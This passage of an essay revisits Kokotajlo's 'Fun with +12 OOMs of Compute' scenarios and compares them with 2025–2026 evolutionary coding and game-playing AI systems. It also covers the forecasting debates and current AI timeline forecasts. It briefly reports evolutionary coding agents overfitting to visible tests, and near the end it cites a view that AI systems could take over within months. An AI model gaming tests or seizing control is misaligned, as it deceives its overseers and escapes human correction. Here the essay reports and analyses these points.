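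Shah's argument seems stronger. Simulating a worm takes very little compute, so something else must have delayed a convincing simulation, probably a lack of knowledge about how the worm's neurons work. Neuromorph's search would have to make up for the same lack of knowledge about a human brain, which is hundreds of millions of times larger. Kokotajlo's point about genes gives some reason to think human brains would be easier to simulate per neuron, but he was guessing, and he considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed.

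### What researchers built instead

Much of Amp is now ordinary software. Language-model agents search the web, write and run code, keep notes and hand parts of a job to other agents. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a very small bureaucracy. One Gemini model watches a video game and gives written instructions to a faster model that works the controls. The Gemini model also writes a summary that it reads at its next call.

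The closest thing to Amp's breeding is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the high scorers become parents of the next generation (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). That year, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

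AlphaEvolve breeds programs that each solve one problem, whereas Kokotajlo wanted Amp to breed agents that could do almost anything. People also have to supply AlphaEvolve's instructions, starting program and evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), its language model doesn't learn during the search, while Amp's bureaucracies could train new copies of GPT-7.

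The evaluator may be the most important of these differences. A computer can count multiplications, but Kokotajlo doesn't explain how anyone would score three years of general work by 50,000 bureaucracies. Even simple scores can mislead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied four systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. Two of them overfitted on at least 30% of their programming-contest problems, meaning that their programs improved on the visible tests but not on hidden ones.

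The study also gives some idea of what the extra generations might achieve. It covers 121 runs of 100 steps, with a total of 18,400 model calls, while Amp would make 2.5 × 10^17. Most steps were unproductive. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six rewrites away from the starting one. About 30% of the lines that the models added exactly matched lines they had deleted earlier, and the most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) casts further doubt on how much the evolutionary part contributes.

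People still do much of the work, too. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on a number that describes how fast computers can multiply very large matrices by only 0.000162, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers designed an optimisation method that achieved about 60% of this improvement, and AlphaEvolve's refinements achieved the rest.

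Newer systems give the language model more to do. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses persistent agents that design and run experiments as part of the search, which is a step towards Amp. All this suggests a partial answer to the reviewer's question about GPT-3. Breeding depends on a model that can propose useful changes, and GPT-3 probably couldn't, however many generations a team ran.

Nobody has built anything close to OmegaStar. The nearest system in breadth is *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It learns by imitating human players rather than by playing the games itself, and its 500 million parameters make it about two million times smaller than OmegaStar. After a little training on a game held out of the original data, it completed up to 52% more tasks than an identical model trained from scratch. In another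 test, the average gain was only 10%.

SIMA 2 covers fewer games but understands much more. It is a small Gemini model trained on ten virtual worlds, mostly with recordings of people playing, then by some trial and error. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor. In Minecraft, which it wasn't trained on, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two categories for the earlier version. It can also practise in a new game while another Gemini model sets the tasks and scores the attempts, so people don't have to write a reward for every game. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it still struggled with long-term planning.

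In this case the general knowledge came from language and the game skills came later, whereas Kokotajlo started with games and added language. Playing games didn't make SIMA 2 a better reasoner, either. After its game training, it scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test. But general knowledge wasn't enough for games, since Gemini models without the extra training succeeded at only 3% to 7% of the tasks. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), the best of eight general-purpose models averaged 0.47 across five action games, though none of the eight was among the strongest models available at the time.

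Skills do transfer between similar games. *Odysseus* (2026) describes a model that practised on five levels of *Super Mario Land* and also improved at *Super Mario Bros.* *GameWAM* (2026) moved an agent from Minecraft to a similar game without further training. The agent chopped down trees in 85% of attempts but killed cows in only 10%. These results make Kokotajlo's "maybe" look reasonable for related games, but they are weak evidence that 30,000 games would produce an agent able to transform the economy.

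All these systems, like Kokotajlo's other four scenarios, start from a design that people already had. OmegaStar enlarges AlphaStar, and Amp's breeding rearranges the calls to a network whose design is settled. Skunkworks improves machines that engineers know how to simulate. Neuromorph comes closest to Crystal Nights because its search can change how neurons behave, but it gets most of its structure from a brain scan. In Crystal Nights, the search has to find the design of the mind. AlphaEvolve can make progress in 100 steps because its mutations come from a model trained on an enormous amount of code. The breeders in Crystal Nights would have no such guide to the missing ingredient, so they would have to rely on random mutations and a great many generations.

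## What the scenarios imply about when transformative AI arrives

Kokotajlo's argument about dates needs only one of the five projects to work, so it can hold even if each of them is quite doubtful. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he answered Question Two with 90%. His own reasoning led him to 99%, because he couldn't describe a halfway plausible world in which every project failed, but he subtracted nine points for unknown problems and the views of people who disagreed.

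Kokotajlo also asked readers to vote. He had expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%, and was surprised when nearly everyone agreed with him. The voters were not a random sample, since they had chosen to read a long forum post about powerful AI and answer its poll. In conversation he found a few people with lower answers, and he lowered his own to 80% because of their arguments.

### The missing 20%

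One way to fail is for the gains from bigger networks to run out. Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening within the first six OOMs at about 20%. He then guessed that there was a 15% chance of both scaled-up networks failing, and a 30% chance that none of the other three projects would work either. Multiplied together, these give a 4.5% chance of total failure, or an answer of about 95%. (His comment names Crystal Nights and OmegaStar as the pair with the 15% chance. He evidently meant Amp and OmegaStar, as he had just written that Crystal Nights didn't depend on scaling laws.)

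By the same arithmetic, if Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph were all certain to fail, the answer would drop only from about 95% to 85%. But Kokotajlo said he could easily be persuaded to raise the remaining 15% chance of failure to 40%, and then losing the three projects would lower the answer from 88% to 60%. The problems with rerunning evolution therefore matter more to a reader who doubts scaling, because that reader's forecast depends more on at least one of these three projects working.

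Kokotajlo took off another ten points for the possibility that long tasks need far more training than short ones. Cotra's formula multiplies the compute by the horizon length, so +12 OOMs might produce excellent chatbots that still couldn't manage a year-long project. He thought it unlikely that this was an "Iron Law of Learning" that also applied to Amp's bureaucracies and the creatures of Crystal Nights, as it would have to be to rule out all five scenarios. He took off the last five points for unknowns, including a mental ingredient so hard to find that even Crystal Nights and Neuromorph wouldn't produce it.

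Kokotajlo refused to go lower. Some people told him that 80% seemed right but that the real answer should be about 50%, because everything turns out harder than it looks. He thought the opposite biases, such as wanting to sound respectable, were probably stronger. He made only a small, grudging allowance for the longer timelines of academics, economists and financial markets. By the end he was more confident that he was basically right, because he had heard the counterarguments and didn't find them very strong.

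### From a probability to a date

In Cotra's model, the largest project can't afford the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP until around 2050. The chance of TAI by any earlier year therefore depends entirely on the part of the requirements distribution below 10^35. Kokotajlo raised that part from 50% to 80% and kept its shape, which multiplies every probability in it by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. For the year by which Cotra had given TAI a 30% chance, the result is:

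30% × 1.6 = 48%

That year was a little after 2040, so the median moves about ten years earlier, from roughly 2050 to roughly 2040.

Kokotajlo considered this a conservative estimate. The rescaled distribution drops abruptly at 10^35 FLOP for no good reason. If it tapered off smoothly, more of the probability would lie at smaller amounts of compute and the median would be earlier. His original answer of 90%, which he later lowered to 80%, would also give an earlier date, but not by much. It would multiply the early probabilities by 1.8, which would put the new median at Cotra's old 28% point.

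### Does a ceiling say anything about the floor?

Kokotajlo used the hypothetical of 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute to argue that TAI probably requires no more than that. He did not expect anyone to have that much compute soon, as he told Shimi, Collman and Perret, whose review had first taken the post to assume this. Anyone who accepts his argument has to move probability from larger requirements to smaller ones, and some of it should go to +6 OOMs or less, which projects might reach fairly soon.

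Shimi wasn't convinced, and asked why showing how to make a product with a trillion dollars should change anyone's mind about making it with a million. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that your town is building a bridge, and you have no idea whether it will take a hundred tons of steel or a billion. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You would rule out the enormous figures, but you wouldn't move all their probability to figures just below 450,000. You would also think a few hundred tons more likely than before.

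Collman objected that this depends on why you thought the small figures were possible. In his example, you flip two fair coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. Before you look, the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then see that the second coin landed heads, you can't have scored 3. Spreading its 25% proportionally over the other two scores would give 67% for 1 and 33% for 2. But the first coin doesn't depend on the second, so the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50% and the whole 25% goes to a score of 2.

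A very small requirement for TAI might resemble a score of 1. Most of Collman's probability for requirements below about +4 came from surprising effects, such as several techniques combining unexpectedly well. OmegaStar and the other scenarios are straightforward uses of large amounts of compute and provide little evidence about such surprises, so after reading the post he raised his probability for the low range only very slightly.

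Kokotajlo pointed out that even in the coin example, you delete possibilities and rescale the rest. Seeing heads on the second coin eliminates half of the ways to score 1 and every way to score 3. His post would leave the low range unchanged only if it ruled out a similar share of the low possibilities, and he saw no reason it would, since it hardly discussed them. He added that the case for +12 supports +11 or +10 nearly as well, so the probability should start falling well before +12.

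He also thought the alternative looked overconfident. Someone who gives 80% to +12 or less but only 20% to +6 or less has to fit 60% between +7 and +12, leaving only 20% above +12. This person must think +11 is far more likely to be the requirement than +13. Nobody in 2021 understood AI well enough to draw such a fine distinction. Shimi was willing to defend something like it, arguing that if a trillion times more compute failed, another factor of ten probably wouldn't remove the obstacle.

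Collman is right that ruling out large compute requirements doesn't automatically make small ones proportionally more likely. But his objection weakens forecasts for the 2020s more than it weakens Kokotajlo's median. Even if all the extra 30 percentage points went between +7 and +12 OOMs, the median would still come before 2050. The chance of success within six OOMs wouldn't change, though, and Kokotajlo needed that chance to be high to expect TAI by 2030.

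### Carlsmith's numbers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a report on the risk from power-seeking AI, discussed the post with Kokotajlo and gave his own estimates. He was forecasting AI that has advanced skills, makes plans and understands its strategic situation, a slightly different milestone from TAI. He gave +12 OOMs a 65% chance of being enough and +6 a 25% chance, and thought such systems had about a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Kokotajlo's estimate for 2030 was 50%.

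Carlsmith didn't accept that a high probability of transformative AI with 12 orders of magnitude more compute implies half as much probability with 6. After Kokotajlo drew some graphs, Carlsmith conceded that this might be roughly true for someone whose probability at 12 is 80%. His own was 65%, which allowed a flatter curve with most of its weight above 6. Kokotajlo thought that 20% and 50% called for much the same decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference mattered, especially if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early.

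Carlsmith also wondered whether people in earlier decades could have used the same method to predict that AI was close. Kokotajlo said they couldn't have. If you had described Amp(GPT-7) to experts in 2010, they would have doubted it could write a grammatical sentence, because nobody had yet seen language models improve with size. Compute for AI was also growing by only one or two OOMs a decade, so even someone convinced that +12 OOMs was enough would have expected a long wait.

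Kokotajlo later used Carlsmith's percentages to estimate a date. If 25% of the probability lies below +6 and 65% below +12, the median might be around +10, or 3 × 10^33 FLOP. He entered this in an online calculator that models AI progress and got a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033. The +10 was a guess, but the result shows that a fairly moderate answer to Question Two can still produce a short timeline if compute grows quickly.

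### Compute overhang

The calculator comes from a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson extended Cotra's framework to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Like Kokotajlo, he measured the distance to powerful AI in OOMs of training compute using 2020's algorithms. OOMs can also describe takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from useful to transformative. If effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows tenfold a year, a gap of four OOMs takes four years to cross, or less if AI is helping with the research.

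A compute overhang would shorten this. In an overhang, far more compute is available than current methods use, so anyone who finds a better method can scale it up immediately. Kokotajlo's hypothetical is about as extreme as an overhang could be, because researchers with the ideas of 2016 suddenly have a trillion times more hardware. In the real world, someone trains a +5 system before anyone can afford +6, and people have a chance to see what it does. With the fairy's gift, a laboratory could go from GPT-3 to GPT-7 without building anything in between.

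An overhang would matter most in the kind of world that Crystal Nights is meant for, where today's networks lack an essential ingredient. Companies in that world might spend many years building data centres for systems that never became transformative. Whoever then discovered the ingredient could use all that hardware at once, so a long wait would end in a fast takeoff. If the networks lack nothing essential, progress should be more gradual, because companies put new compute to work as soon as they can afford it.

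Few people seem to have used the five scenarios in arguments about overhang or takeoff. The counting method has been more useful, and one commenter on the post called it the best available way to forecast timelines.

### How fast the OOMs arrived

In 2021, the researcher Abram Demski challenged Kokotajlo on the growth forecast. The long-run trend was for AI compute to grow by about one OOM every six or seven years, and at that rate +12 OOMs would take about 75 years. Kokotajlo replied that spending would rise as people saw that powerful AI was near, and that algorithms would improve. He was "quite confident" that if +6 OOMs would be enough with the ideas of 2020, TAI would arrive by 2030. He thought the same was probably true of +8.

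Growth was much faster than Cotra had expected. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) takes its figures from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch AI's projections for the next few years. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations at a constant rate.

| | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's figures |
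|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to gain 6 OOMs | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |
| Time to gain 12 OOMs | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

Cotra had predicted spending and hardware prices quite well. Most of the error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress, the part of the model she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no system has yet performed. Later research found that the pace varies enormously between tasks, and that it is faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones like the image classification task in that study.

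When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. That 13-year shift is larger than the ten years Kokotajlo got by changing the answer to Question Two. In hindsight, the growth of effective compute deserved at least as much attention as the requirements distribution.

GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020. Six and a half years of 10.7-fold growth a year would put the frontier at about +6.7 OOMs by the end of 2026, slightly past the +6 that Kokotajlo cared about. This rough extrapolation could easily be wrong by an OOM. Only about 3.6 of those OOMs would come from actual computation, in a training run of around 10^27 FLOP. The rest would come from better algorithms, whose contribution is harder to measure. At the same pace, +8 would arrive in early 2028, so the growth Kokotajlo's 2030 prediction needed seems to be on schedule.

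It isn't yet clear whether +6 is enough. The world economy isn't growing ten times faster, as Cotra's definition of TAI requires, but the newest systems have had little time to change it. If +6 turns out to be too little, Carlsmith's figures would put 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points between +6 and +12, a 53% chance that the next six OOMs suffice. Kokotajlo gave the lower and upper halves of the range about equal weight, so his 80% would become 67%. Both would still consider success more likely than not within about six more years at the current pace, though spending can't keep growing this quickly forever.

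Two of Kokotajlo's reasons for lowering his answer also look weaker now. According to Alexander, the scaling laws have mostly held. He reports that AI systems were already close to handling work that takes a skilled person a day, and he doubts that TAI needs a horizon of years, since people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. If he's right about the horizon, Cotra's highest estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network is probably too high.

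### Forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its December 2025 model still works in effective compute, but estimates how much is needed from measured "time horizons" instead of from brains or imaginary megaprojects. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes about half the time. The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

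Time horizons have a similar weakness to the five scenarios, in that nobody knows how large a number is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. In the second, which they prefer, they subtract one from the speed-up, so that working 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5, and estimate how long the result takes to double.

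The forecasts shortened sharply that November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone must be making progress about 1.7 times faster. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

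Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

These forecasts depend much less on Question Two than Kokotajlo's did in 2021. They start from a measured acceleration, so the main uncertainties are whether the measurement is right and whether the trend will continue. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, if AI's share of the acceleration were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would be much weaker evidence for 2027.
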